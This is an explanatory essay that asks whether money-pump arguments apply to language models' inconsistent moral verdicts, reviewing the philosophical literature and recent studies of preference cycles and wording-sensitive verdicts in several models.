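# Does the money-pump argument apply to inconsistent moral verdicts from AI models?

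## What a money pump is and what it is meant to show

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use the idea to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. They usually apply it to cyclic preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever of the three the agent holds, it prefers another, so a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap, return it to its original item after three swaps, and then repeat the process.

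Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give inconsistent answers. Suppose someone asks a model whether a parent may secretly read a teenager's messages. The model answers that this is wrong, but an hour later, in another conversation with slightly different wording, it answers that the same act is acceptable. Each answer is a moral verdict, meaning an answer on whether an act is right, wrong or permitted, or on which of two acts is morally better. The two verdicts cannot both be correct, so they form a verdict conflict. Can someone use that conflict to exploit the model, as a trader exploits an agent with circular preferences?

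The two cases look alike. Whether we can reason from one to the other depends on what a money pump needs in order to work, which is easiest to see with people and cash.

### The professor and the dean

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the standard example, set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a new professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor cares about both rank and pay. One step in rank matters more to her than $500, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which outweighs the difference in rank, so she prefers C to A.

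Her current offer is A. The dean hints that she could have C instead, and she slips him $20 for it. He then says that B is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, so she gives him another $20 to switch. Finally, he offers her A, which is more prestigious still, and she pays a third $20. She is back with A and $60 poorer, although she preferred what she got in each swap to what she gave up. As long as losing the $60 does not change how she ranks the jobs, the dean can offer her C and start again.

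The argument needs only one of the three fees, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In their version, the professor swaps A for C and C for B at no charge, and pays only on the last swap, from B back to A. She ends up with contract A and less money. Gustafsson calls this a souring of A, written A−, which is a version of A that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. The professor prefers A to A−, but she also prefers A− to B, so she takes the last swap and ends with A− when she could have kept A by making no swaps.

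Gustafsson argues that an agent who strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer X after some loss, perhaps a tiny one. In symbols, with ≻ for "is preferred to", whenever X ≻ Y there is a souring X−, a worse version of X, such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y. This is his reply to the objection that she could prefer A to B but refuse to pay even a cent for the difference. The dean does not need to know how large a loss she would accept, as long as his fee is small enough.

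Some agents care only about things that come in indivisible units, such as coins of the smallest denomination. Even the smallest possible loss may be too large for them to accept in a trade. The exploiter can instead ask them to accept a small chance of that loss. The exploiter then gains only some of the time but still risks nothing.

No single step the professor takes is stupid, which is typical of cycles. Another of Gustafsson's examples concerns coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. A drinker who cannot taste the difference one lump makes prefers the cup with less sugar, for her health. So she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because she has a sweet tooth, she prefers three. A cycle can also come from deferring to other people. If a third of a group ranks the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and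 the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Someone who always sides with the majority will therefore have cyclic preferences too.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea of exposing an incoherent mind by trading with it goes back to *Truth and Probability* (Ramsey, 1931), written in 1926 and published after Ramsey's death. Ramsey argued that if a person's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, which he thought absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person, who would lose whatever happened.

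Philosophers now call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that lose an agent money whatever happens, even though they are priced by the agent's own stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent who assigns a probability of 0.51 to both a claim and its denial. The agent therefore pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

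Ramsey mentioned the bettor only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant the remark to show. But he did connect it to preference. In his system, beliefs that break the laws of probability also break the laws of preference between options, one of which rules out circular preferences.

The job-offer example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). In it, Mr. S. faces a cynical department head, chooses among the same three jobs, and pays $25 for each swap. The paper's main objection to Mr. S. is that a rational choice picks an option to which the agent prefers no other, and he has no such option because, whichever job he takes, he prefers another. This objection doesn't involve money. The paid swaps come afterwards, in a scene the paper credits to Norman Dalkey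 of the Rand Corporation, which ends just as Mr. S. is about to repeat the cycle. Gustafsson doubts that the scene was meant to show a man paying for what he could have kept. He thinks it may only have been meant to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

### What the pump needs

The dean's scheme has five parts: the professor's preferences form a cycle, she acts on the offers, she has something she values and can lose, she is a single agent who faces all of the offers, and the dean gains. The dean is an example of an adversary, whoever chooses the offers or questions to profit from an agent's inconsistency.

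The money pump works only if the professor's preferences form a cycle and stay the same throughout the trades. After she has swapped A for C, she must still prefer B to C, or she will turn down the dean's second offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explicitly assume that preferences stay constant in this way.

The professor must also act on her preferences for the pump to work. The dean earns money only when she hands over the contract and the cash, not when she remarks that she would rather have C than A. Davidson and colleagues observed that what counts as a preference depends on the inquirer's purpose. An economist may look at whether a man will work longer for one thing than for another, while a psychologist may be content with his remark that he prefers this coloured card to that one. A money pump requires the economist's kind of preference, but a chatbot's moral verdict, taken by itself,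 is much closer to a stated preference like the one about the cards.

What the agent loses need not be money. Gustafsson insists that money has no special link to rationality, since someone who does not care about having more of it does nothing irrational by giving it away. The agent could instead lose an hour of sleep or a good seat at dinner. But the agent must care about something that the adversary can make worse. Otherwise the adversary cannot sour any of the options, and the agent is no worse off after going round the circle.

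A money pump requires that the same agent make all the trades, which is easy to overlook in the dean example because it involves only one professor. Suppose instead that the dean makes his three swaps with three different people, each of whom pays $20 for a job she prefers to the one she had. He still collects $60, but each of them got what she paid for, and none paid for something she could have kept.

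A similar problem arises for a single person's choices over time. Davidson and colleagues noted that, because choices happen one after another, each might reflect a perfectly rational ranking that the person holds only at that moment. They therefore treated preferences as dispositions that last for a while, and particular choices as evidence of them. On this view, they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if it turned out that he had changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after his first two choices.

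Rabinowicz (2014) adds in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that the agent must make its decisions separately, though it must still be unified enough for the loss to be its own. Nobody can exploit an agent that reasons competently, prefers to be better off, and makes one joint decision about all the offers, whatever is wrong with its preferences. A professor who considered the dean's three swaps as a single package would be comparing contract A with contract A minus $60, and would keep her money.

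The dean, who is the adversary here, gets back every contract he hands over, so the $60 is pure profit. *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a scheme without this feature. All three options in the cycle are on offer, and the agent ends up paying for one it could have had for free. But the exploiter cannot tell in advance which one it will be, and may have to give up B or C in return for A. Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation, because the exploiter might lose by the deal and the agent might end up with something it likes better than what it had at the start.

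A money pump must lead an agent to give an exploiter something for nothing, because taking the worse of two available options is not enough to show irrationality. Gustafsson supports this with an endless series of offers. Each offer adds a little money, and the agent may stop after any of them, but an agent that accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever the agent stops, accepting one more offer would have left it richer. So even an agent that simply prefers more money to less is bound to forgo a sure benefit, and it would be absurd to call that preference irrational. Agents with sensible preferences can, however, avoid giving an exploiter something for nothing.

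For the test to be fair, the adversary must also not rely on any knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks, and the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance. A buyer who pays too much for a car because only the seller knows about the cracked engine block has been unlucky or badly informed, but there may be nothing wrong with her preferences. An exploit counts against an agent's preferences only if those preferences made it possible. This condition can weaken the dean's case as well as support it, since an agent that knows what is coming may escape the simple pump by foresight (predicting its own later choices and taking them into account now) or by resolute choice (keeping to an earlier plan even when it now prefers to depart from it).

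### A warning, or a display of a flaw

The professor's $60 can be taken as proof of two different things, and people who cite money pumps do not always say which they mean.

On one reading, the argument is a warning that agents with circular preferences will lose money, sleep or whatever else they value, and should change their preferences to stop the losses. Its strength then depends on how likely these agents are to meet someone who would exploit them, which is an empirical matter of degree, and most people never meet such a person.

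Rabinowicz defends a more cautious version of this reading. He argues that money pumps and Dutch books show that if an agent intends to make its decisions one by one, it should have preferences without cycles and beliefs that fit the laws of probability. Making all its decisions jointly would also protect it, but that takes more effort than keeping its preferences orderly. It may also be impossible over time, because the agent may not have enough self-control to follow a plan far into the future.

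On the other reading, the loss illustrates that something is already wrong with the preferences, whether or not anybody ever suffers it. This is the reading in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. His argument starts from the premise that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. He then describes a possible situation in which an agent with cyclic preferences, choosing rationally at each step, is bound to do that. The last premise is that rational preferences never force an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, however improbable. This premise rests on the idea that rationality is not a matter of luck, so whether the professor is rational cannot depend on which dean she happens to get. It follows that the cyclic preferences were irrational all along. The fault lies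 in the structure of her preferences, and her individual choices may have been the best she could make given that structure.

The premise about luck is the most important of these, because it makes a loss that might never happen count against the preferences the agent has now. The argument also assumes that the pump is possible. Gustafsson calls this assumption substantial, since some outcomes might be unable to follow one another in the order the trades require.

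Ramsey's two remarks correspond roughly to the two readings. It is a flaw for a person's choices to depend on the form of the offer, even if no bettor is there to exploit it. If a bettor does exploit it, the person also loses money.

This difference matters for a language model. If the money pump is a warning, the question about the teenager's messages is empirical, and the warning does not apply to a model that nobody can exploit. If it is a display, nobody has to actually exploit the model, but there must still be a possible series of offers that would leave it worse off by its own standards. Philosophers disagree about how much the display adds to the observation that the preferences conflict.

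### How a language model answers

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete. The text the model works from is called its context, and is normally the conversation so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts everything in a request as context, including the developer's standing instructions, every message and any attached documents. It also counts the answer as the model writes it, and any reasoning the model writes beforehand. Some Claude models can handle a context of up to a million tokens.

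A language model usually picks its next token by sampling, which means drawing at random from the probabilities it gives to possible tokens, so the same question can get different answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must state a choice in a single token, the rule for this draw is exactly the conditional logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972. Each possible answer has a score, and the probability of an answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the answers.

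If a model must answer "wrong" or "acceptable", and its score for "wrong" is higher by exactly 1, the probability of "wrong" is *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73 percent, and the probability of "acceptable" is about 27 percent. If the model gets the identical question in two separate conversations, the chance that its answers conflict is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39 percent. Such a conflict is not a change of mind in any sense that Davidson and colleagues would have recognised, because the scores are the same both times and only the random draw differs. The case is more complicated when a model writes out its reasoning first, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* leaves open whether the preferences it measures persist under deliberation.

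Answers also differ with context. A new wording or an extra paragraph of background can change the scores themselves, so verdicts may conflict even without random sampling. The same paper found that models' choices can change when irrelevant features of the menu change, which is very nearly what Ramsey called absurd. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which applies Dutch books to language models, observes that whoever asks a question can choose its language and format, and that this choice is no evidence of whether the claim is true. An adversary can therefore keep rephrasing a question until the model gives the answer they want.

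Finally, separate conversations share nothing by default. Anthropic tells developers that its interface for sending messages to Claude is stateless, meaning it does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next. Claude appears to remember earlier messages in a conversation because the developer's program sends the full history with each new one. A developer can build a product that passes notes from one conversation to another.

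If the dean makes his three offers to such a model in one conversation, the earlier swaps and fees are all in the context when the last offer arrives. If he opens a new conversation for each offer, the same model replies each time, but without the earlier swaps in its context. Only the dean then has the complete record, an advantage the fairness condition was meant to exclude.

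## Which conflicts between moral verdicts form a cycle, and how often models show them

A money pump needs trades, and a trade needs two options. The conflict over the teenager's messages involves only one act, reading them secretly, which the model called "wrong" in one conversation and "acceptable" in the other. Verdicts like these classify an act without ranking it against others, so an adversary who hears both still has no trade to offer.

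If reading the messages is wrong, then leaving them unread is presumably better, and a model that acted on this verdict might give something up to switch from reading to not reading. But the verdict that reading is acceptable gives the model no reason to give anything up to switch back, because an acceptable act need not be better than the alternative. The verdicts would form a cycle only if the other conversation had produced a stronger one, say that a responsible parent must read the messages, because "forbidden" and "required" rank the two options in opposite ways.

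Adding more acts doesn't help the adversary. Suppose a model always takes a permitted act over a forbidden one. If every act keeps its label, a series of swaps from forbidden acts to permitted ones ends after one step. The swaps can form a loop only if some act's label changes between questions.

Comparisons give the adversary more to exploit. Suppose the model judges reading the messages better than questioning the teenager's friends, because fewer people learn of the worry. It judges questioning the friends better than taking the phone away, because that is milder. And it judges taking the phone away better than reading the messages, because that is at least done openly. These judgments form a cycle like the professor's, with acts instead of contracts, and each comparison has a decent reason, as hers did.

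Models also produce conflicts that don't look like cycles. A model may reverse its comparison of two acts when the wording changes, state a principle that conflicts with its verdict on a case, or give different answers to the same question because of sampling.

A conflict between a stated principle and a verdict on a case does not form a separate kind of cycle. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a mother with late-stage dementia who wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child can gently tell her the truth or say that he is at the grocery store. Suppose a model states that one must never deceive one's parents, and then approves of the lie. The principle implies that the truth is better here, but the verdict implies the opposite. If the model only recites the principle, the adversary can get it to swap at most once,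 from the truth to the lie. To get the model back to the truth, the adversary needs an occasion on which the principle decides the choice, such as an offer that describes the same choice in terms of duty, and the conflict is then a comparison that reverses with the wording.

### When two wordings describe the same options

A reversal can create a two-step loop. Suppose the model is acting for the child and currently plans to tell the truth. An adversary describes the lie as a comfort to a frightened woman, and the model switches to the lie. The adversary then describes the lie as the deception of a dying parent, and the model switches back, but to a slightly worse version of telling the truth. It could have kept the original plan by refusing to switch.

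Gustafsson's definition of strict preference rules out a two-step cycle. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y and does not like Y at least as much as X, so it cannot also strictly prefer Y to X. A reversal is therefore not a cycle within one fixed set of preferences. Either the model's preference changes with the wording, or the model forms a preference only in response to the wording. An adversary can still lead the model through a loop of trades, because the adversary words each offer and needs only the resulting choice. Such a loop is closer to Ramsey's complaint, that choices depend on the form of the offer, than to the professor's cyclic preferences.

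Conflicting verdicts on two wordings form a cycle only if both wordings describe the same two options. If they don't, the model has made two choices among four options, and both may be sensible. Someone has to decide whether the options are the same before counting the conflict as a cycle.

Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them, a rule he calls the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. He applies it to a traveller who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences appear to form a cycle, but staying at home makes the traveller a coward only when the alternative was mountaineering. If it is rational to care about cowardice, "home" stands for two different outcomes, and the preferences form a ranking without a cycle.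 From most to least preferred, the outcomes are: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home as a coward.

The rule can also restore the cycle if the traveller prefers mountaineering even to staying at home without cowardice. A money pump for these preferences is possible, though one might object that no trader could offer a choice between those two options, since turning down the mountains is what makes the traveller a coward. Gustafsson replies that the traveller may rationally care about the cowardice itself, but not about which alternative was available, and one can imagine a choice between mountaineering and a day at home that involves no cowardice.

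Without such a rule, a defender could excuse any series of choices by treating each description of an act as a separate option. Telling the truth when it is described as honesty would be a different option from telling the truth when it is described as cruelty, and no model would ever contradict itself. The opposite mistake is to treat any two prompts about the same topic as the same choice, which makes every difference between the answers count as an inconsistency.

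So whether two options count as the same depends on what a rational agent may care about, not on what the adversary or the model declares. Some changes are easy to judge, since an option's position on the page or its letter label gives no reason to prefer it. Moral cases are often hard, because whether two descriptions differ in a way that matters is itself a moral question. "Deceiving her" and "comforting her" can both refer to the sentence about the grocery store, in which case they describe the same act. If the second description adds that the mother will forget any answer within minutes, the facts have changed, and a model that changes its verdict may be right to do so.

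### A circle made from consistent rankings

Sampling can produce cycles even when nothing about the question changes. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* gives an example in which a model divides its probability among four rankings of three actions, each of them consistent. When the model chooses between two of the actions, the probability that it picks a given one is the total probability of the rankings that place that action higher.

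| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. This cycle arises in the same way as it does for the person who always sides with the majority of a divided group, with probabilities in place of voters.

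How often the answers form a cycle depends on how the software turns probabilities into answers. If it always picks the most likely answer, they form a cycle every time. If it samples, and each question goes to a separate conversation, the chance of getting the most likely answer to all three questions is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance of a cycle in the opposite direction is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, so the three answers form a cycle 28 percent of the time.

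That is not a lot compared with chance. Three yes-or-no choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. Even a model with a single consistent ranking can come close to that rate. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C, with equal gaps between the scores, and picks the better option in each of those pairs with probability 0.6. The gap between A and C is then twice as large, so under the logit rule for sampling, the model picks A over C with probability of about 0.69. Three sampled answers still form a cycle about 22 percent of the time.

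One cycle in a transcript is therefore poor evidence of a circular preference. Distinguishing a circular preference from an orderly one requires asking each question many times and looking at the most likely answers. In Goldstein's example these form a cycle, while the orderly model's match its ranking.

An adversary can lead a model that samples from consistent rankings around a particular three-answer cycle at most about 30% of the time. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three answers, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. (In Goldstein's example they add up to 1.8.) The chance of getting all three answers is highest when each has a probability of two thirds, and two thirds cubed is about 0.30. The professor, by contrast, completes the cycle every time. If a sampling model completed one particular cycle in half of all attempts across separate conversations, no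 mixture of consistent rankings could account for it.

Goldstein's example does not support his conclusion that next-word prediction guarantees intransitive preferences, just as he thinks it guarantees incoherent probability forecasts, whenever a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. If we replace the ranking C, A, B in the table with B, A, C and keep the four probabilities, B beats A with probability 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.8. The most likely answers then form the ordinary ranking B, A, C, although the model's probability is spread as widely as before. They form a cycle only if the rankings disagree in a circular way, and they cannot form one if a single ranking has more than half of the probability.

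His claim about sampling is also too broad. He holds that a sampling model is open to a money pump as soon as it gives some probability to two rankings, since it can use one ranking for two of the questions and the other for the third. But if the rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C, the model never picks C over either A or B, so its choices never form a cycle of three. It can still answer the question about A and B differently on different occasions.

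Goldstein leaves open how often models are uncertain in the damaging way, which is a question for experiments, and notes that their uncertainty may be limited to rankings that largely agree.

### Circular comparisons in moral choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, made seven models choose which of two characters should be sacrificed. Their material comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people what a self-driving car should do when it must hit somebody. They used 50 characters, each a type of pedestrian such as an executive or an old woman, some with a note on whether the person was crossing legally.

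Fifty characters make 1,225 pairs. Each model was given every pair repeatedly, in four phrasings and both orders, with random letters as labels, so that a bias toward the first option or the letter A would not be mistaken for a moral view. All are open models that anyone can download, released by Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI between September 2024 and spring 2026. They are small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

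One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, produced a simple cycle. It chose to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the executive rather than the old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If the model acted on these choices, an adversary could get it to switch from one victim to the next until it returned to the first.

The study's main statistical test doesn't measure how common such cycles are, because it tests for a broader kind of inconsistency. Researchers usually explain inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Each character has one score, and the model compares two scores after adding independent random errors to them. On this account, if a model picks A over B and B over C at least half of the time each, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In symbols, if p(A,B) and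 p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then p(A,C) ≥ max(p(A,B), p(B,C)). This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

A model can break the condition without its choices forming a cycle. If it picks A over B 80 percent of the time, B over C 80 percent of the time, and A over C only 60 percent of the time, no single noisy ranking could produce those choices. But it still usually picks A over both B and C, and B over C. The choices would form a cycle only if it picked A over C less than 50 percent of the time.

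All seven models broke the condition by more than chance allows, even when the researchers held the phrasing and the order of the options fixed. The researchers measured this by averaging the shortfall from the required probability across triads, then subtracting the shortfall that a noisy single ranking would have produced. For moral choices, the excess ran from 2.6 percentage points in GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 in OLMo 3 7B. This rules out the simplest explanation of the inconsistency, that it is all noise around one ranking. We can't tell from the excess what share of the triads are cycles like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

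The pattern is not limited to morality, although in every model the excess was larger for moral choices than for choosing the funnier of two jokes or the larger of two cities. Cities have a correct order by size, and the models still broke the condition. DeepSeek-R1 14B behaves as if it sometimes takes Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, to be nearly as large as New York. In the ranking it follows most often, Denver comes 41st out of 50. This is confusion about a city's size rather than a conflict of values, and cycles among moral choices may come from the same kind of confusion about particular items.

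Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is, in effect, Goldstein's table fitted to data. The model behaves as if it draws one of up to five rankings for each answer and then follows it, with some errors and some coin tosses. The probability of choosing character i over character j is

Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ],

where πₖ is the chance of drawing ranking k, αₖ is the chance of a coin toss under that ranking, θᵢₖ is the score of character i in it, and σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability by the logit rule.

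The researchers report an effective number of rankings, which gives little weight to rankings that a model rarely draws. For moral choices it was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and between 1.9 and 2.9 for four other models. It was 2.6 for human answers to the same dilemmas. The most common human ranking, with 59 percent of the weight, puts saving children and pregnant women ahead of saving executives and criminals. Another, with 26 percent, puts saving doctors and executives ahead of saving children and pregnant women, so the pooled answers would look very inconsistent if they were treated as one person's.

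In most cases, the mixture predicted answers on pairs the researchers had held back better than a single ranking did, and the gains were among the largest for moral choices. But I would not rely on the exact numbers of rankings.

In the researchers' trials on artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, which makes the figure for DeepSeek-R1 14B doubtful.

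A mixture of rankings does not easily explain the results for Gemma 4 31B. A single ranking fits its moral choices best, with an effective number of 1.0, but it violated the condition for a single noisy ranking by 3.3 percentage points, so something other than a mixture must be involved. Chawla and colleagues mention two possible causes: errors that are correlated across comparisons, which they cannot separate from multiple rankings, and comparison along several dimensions at once. Comparing along several dimensions produced the professor's cycle. If a model compares victims in that way, its cycles are preference cycles in the full sense, and the 30 percent ceiling does not apply to them.

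Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested for cycles more directly, but on older models. He collected answers in October 2024 from 39 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. In 160 rounds, the model then had to pick one of 100 complete sets of ratings, each of which used up a budget of exactly 12 units. Moving the rating of one statement used twice as many units as moving any of the others. That statement changed from round to round, and so did the direction in which moving a rating used any units.

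Economists use this method on shoppers. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out any cycle of these preferences in which at least one is strict. An index from 0 to 1 measures how closely a set of choices obeys the axiom, and a score of 1 means the set contains no such cycles.

No model scored near 1. The highest score was 0.417, from an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Seror then simulated 1,000 sets of random choices from each model's menus and compared them with the model's own choices. Seven of the 39 models did better than at least 95 percent of their simulations, while about two would be expected to do so by chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not among the seven.

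Seror found cycles everywhere, but many of them may come from the study's design. The index treats a model's pick as preferred to everything within the budget, but the model saw only 100 randomly drawn sets. The set that a consistent model would have chosen was often missing. Seror warns that the low scores probably understate how consistent the models are. Some models' answers were also uninformative. Several models always chose the first option, and one from the French company Mistral added that its answer was "just a random selection". For most of the 39 models, the cycles are hard to distinguish from noise.

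### Verdicts that change with the telling

The largest measurements of reversals come from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all available by April 2025, judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame. A fifth model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and the other four gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten posts.

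Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. To measure how much of this came from random sampling, the researchers also ran each original post three times. The three verdicts failed to agree for 3.9 percent of posts with GPT-4.1 and 13.4 percent with DeepSeek V3, so the researchers conclude that small edits do little beyond the models' ordinary noise. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the edits, because one stray verdict in three runs counts as self-disagreement, while each edited post was run only once. Even so, small edits altered 7.3 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, nearly twice its rate of self-disagreement.

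Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Models changed 24.3 percent of their verdicts when the rewritten post told the same story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. The rate was well above noise for every model, at 17.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 30.2 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. Across all kinds of rewriting, 58 percent of the changed verdicts switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

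Two human reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts, and both judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. That is good evidence that changing the point of view leaves the case the same, but for some of the other edits, Gustafsson's question of whether the two versions are the same case is a serious one. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which tends to give her severe anxiety. The original ends with him asking whether he was wrong. The edited version ends with him saying he doesn't think he did anything wrong, and three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. His conduct towards her is the same in both versions, but his attitude to it differs, and a reasonable judge might hold smugness against him.

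Asking for the explanation before the verdict also changed 22.8 percent of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions into the developer's standing message changed 22.5 percent. Neither change alters the story, so differences in the story can't explain these reversals. Four models that write out their reasoning first, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

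An adversary can choose the point of view and, often, the instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that wording easily moves a model's judgement, but they collected verdicts of blame, which do not rank one act above another. To establish a two-step cycle, someone would have to show that wording also reverses a model's choice between two acts. Blame for one person's conduct is at best indirect evidence of such a reversal.

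Nokhiz and colleagues tested three small models released between December 2023 and August 2025: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts in the language of duty, three in the language of outcomes and three in the language of character, then compared the three answers within each set, pair by pair. By their count, 19 of the 108 pairs across the three models, or about 18 percent, contained a contradiction. They also report a contradiction rate of 78 percent, the most alarming number in this literature, but it represents seven of nine pairs, all from the dementia scenario with prompts about duty.

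Some of the contradictions are between a general principle and a particular judgement. In one scenario, an employee has repeatedly broken the rules but shows remorse. Llama answered once that dismissal may be the only right course if the company insists on its policies without exception, and another time that it is essential to look for alternatives to dismissal before making any decision.

The dementia prompts are less convincing. One describes the child's lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful, and another describes telling the truth as rigid adherence to a rule. Both ask whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" is lying in the first and telling the truth in the second, so different answers need not conflict. Nokhiz and colleagues translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Google's Gemini models. In the pair they print, Llama hedged both times, making the right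 choice depend on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. The researchers count the pair as inconsistent because those two conditions are not identical. Neither answer ranks lying above or below telling the truth, so an adversary who had both answers would still not know which option to offer.

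## From stating a verdict to accepting a trade

Suppose an adversary has found a real cycle in a model's verdicts, like the one among reading the teenager's messages, questioning the friends and taking the phone away. The adversary has not gained any money, because the model has only stated three verdicts. Nobody has acted on them, and the model gave nothing up by answering.

Rabinowicz says a money-pump argument has to show that someone who breaks the rule can face a decision problem "in which she will act to her guaranteed disadvantage". A moral verdict is only an assertion. A model that makes two conflicting assertions is wrong at least once, but making them does not leave it worse off.

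To build a money pump from verdicts, the adversary must also assume that whenever the model judges Y better than X, the model, or someone who follows its advice, will give up X and pay a little extra to get Y.

A parent who consults a chatbot could satisfy this premise. She has paid $10 for a month of software that shows her the teenager's messages. The model's first verdict is that taking the phone away would be better, so she cancels the software without a refund and locks up the phone. Its second is that questioning the friends would be better still, so she gives the phone back. Its third is that reading the messages is better than questioning the friends, so she pays another $10 for the software. She is back where she started but has spent an extra $10. The cycle costs her money only if she acts on the verdicts rather than just reading them.

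Gustafsson argues that if an agent strictly prefers Y to X, there is always a small enough fee that it would pay to trade X for Y. A preference in this sense is already a disposition to choose, so the argument does not show that a model that states a verdict would accept the corresponding trade. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's verdict reflects any such disposition.

### Do models act on their answers?

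People's stated preferences differ systematically from their revealed preferences, the ones their choices show. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that the same is true of AI models. It cites Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between the values that language models state and the actions they take when those values are at stake.

Researchers use "revealed" in different ways, however. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in response to abstract prompts, and its revealed preferences as the decisions it makes in concrete, detailed scenarios. By this definition, a model that forbids deceiving one's parents and then approves of the lie about the grocery store has a stated preference for the truth and a revealed preference for the lie. But both preferences are answers to questions, and nobody has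 told the mother anything. The gap between them is therefore another verdict conflict, and the model has still not made a trade with the adversary.

*AI Revealed Preferences* used a stricter test, in which twenty models from ten providers had to perform the tasks they chose. In one part, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. All twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. These choices have consequences, which makes them more like the professor's, but they are about work, so we can't infer from them whether a model that calls an act wrong would give anything up to avoid it. A pump built on this design would have to get a model to accept extra work each time it switched to a task it preferred, until it was back at the first task.

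Fees are a further difficulty. Experimenters can usually assume that human subjects want more money, and can pay them accordingly. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) says that any such assumption about a model is hard to justify and that it is difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation, so it assumes nothing about what the models value.

They also asked for beliefs and actions in separate conversations, because people who have just stated a belief may act differently as a result. Tests of moral verdicts need the same precaution. If a model says that reading the messages is wrong and then declines to read them in its next reply, it may have declined only because of what it had just said.

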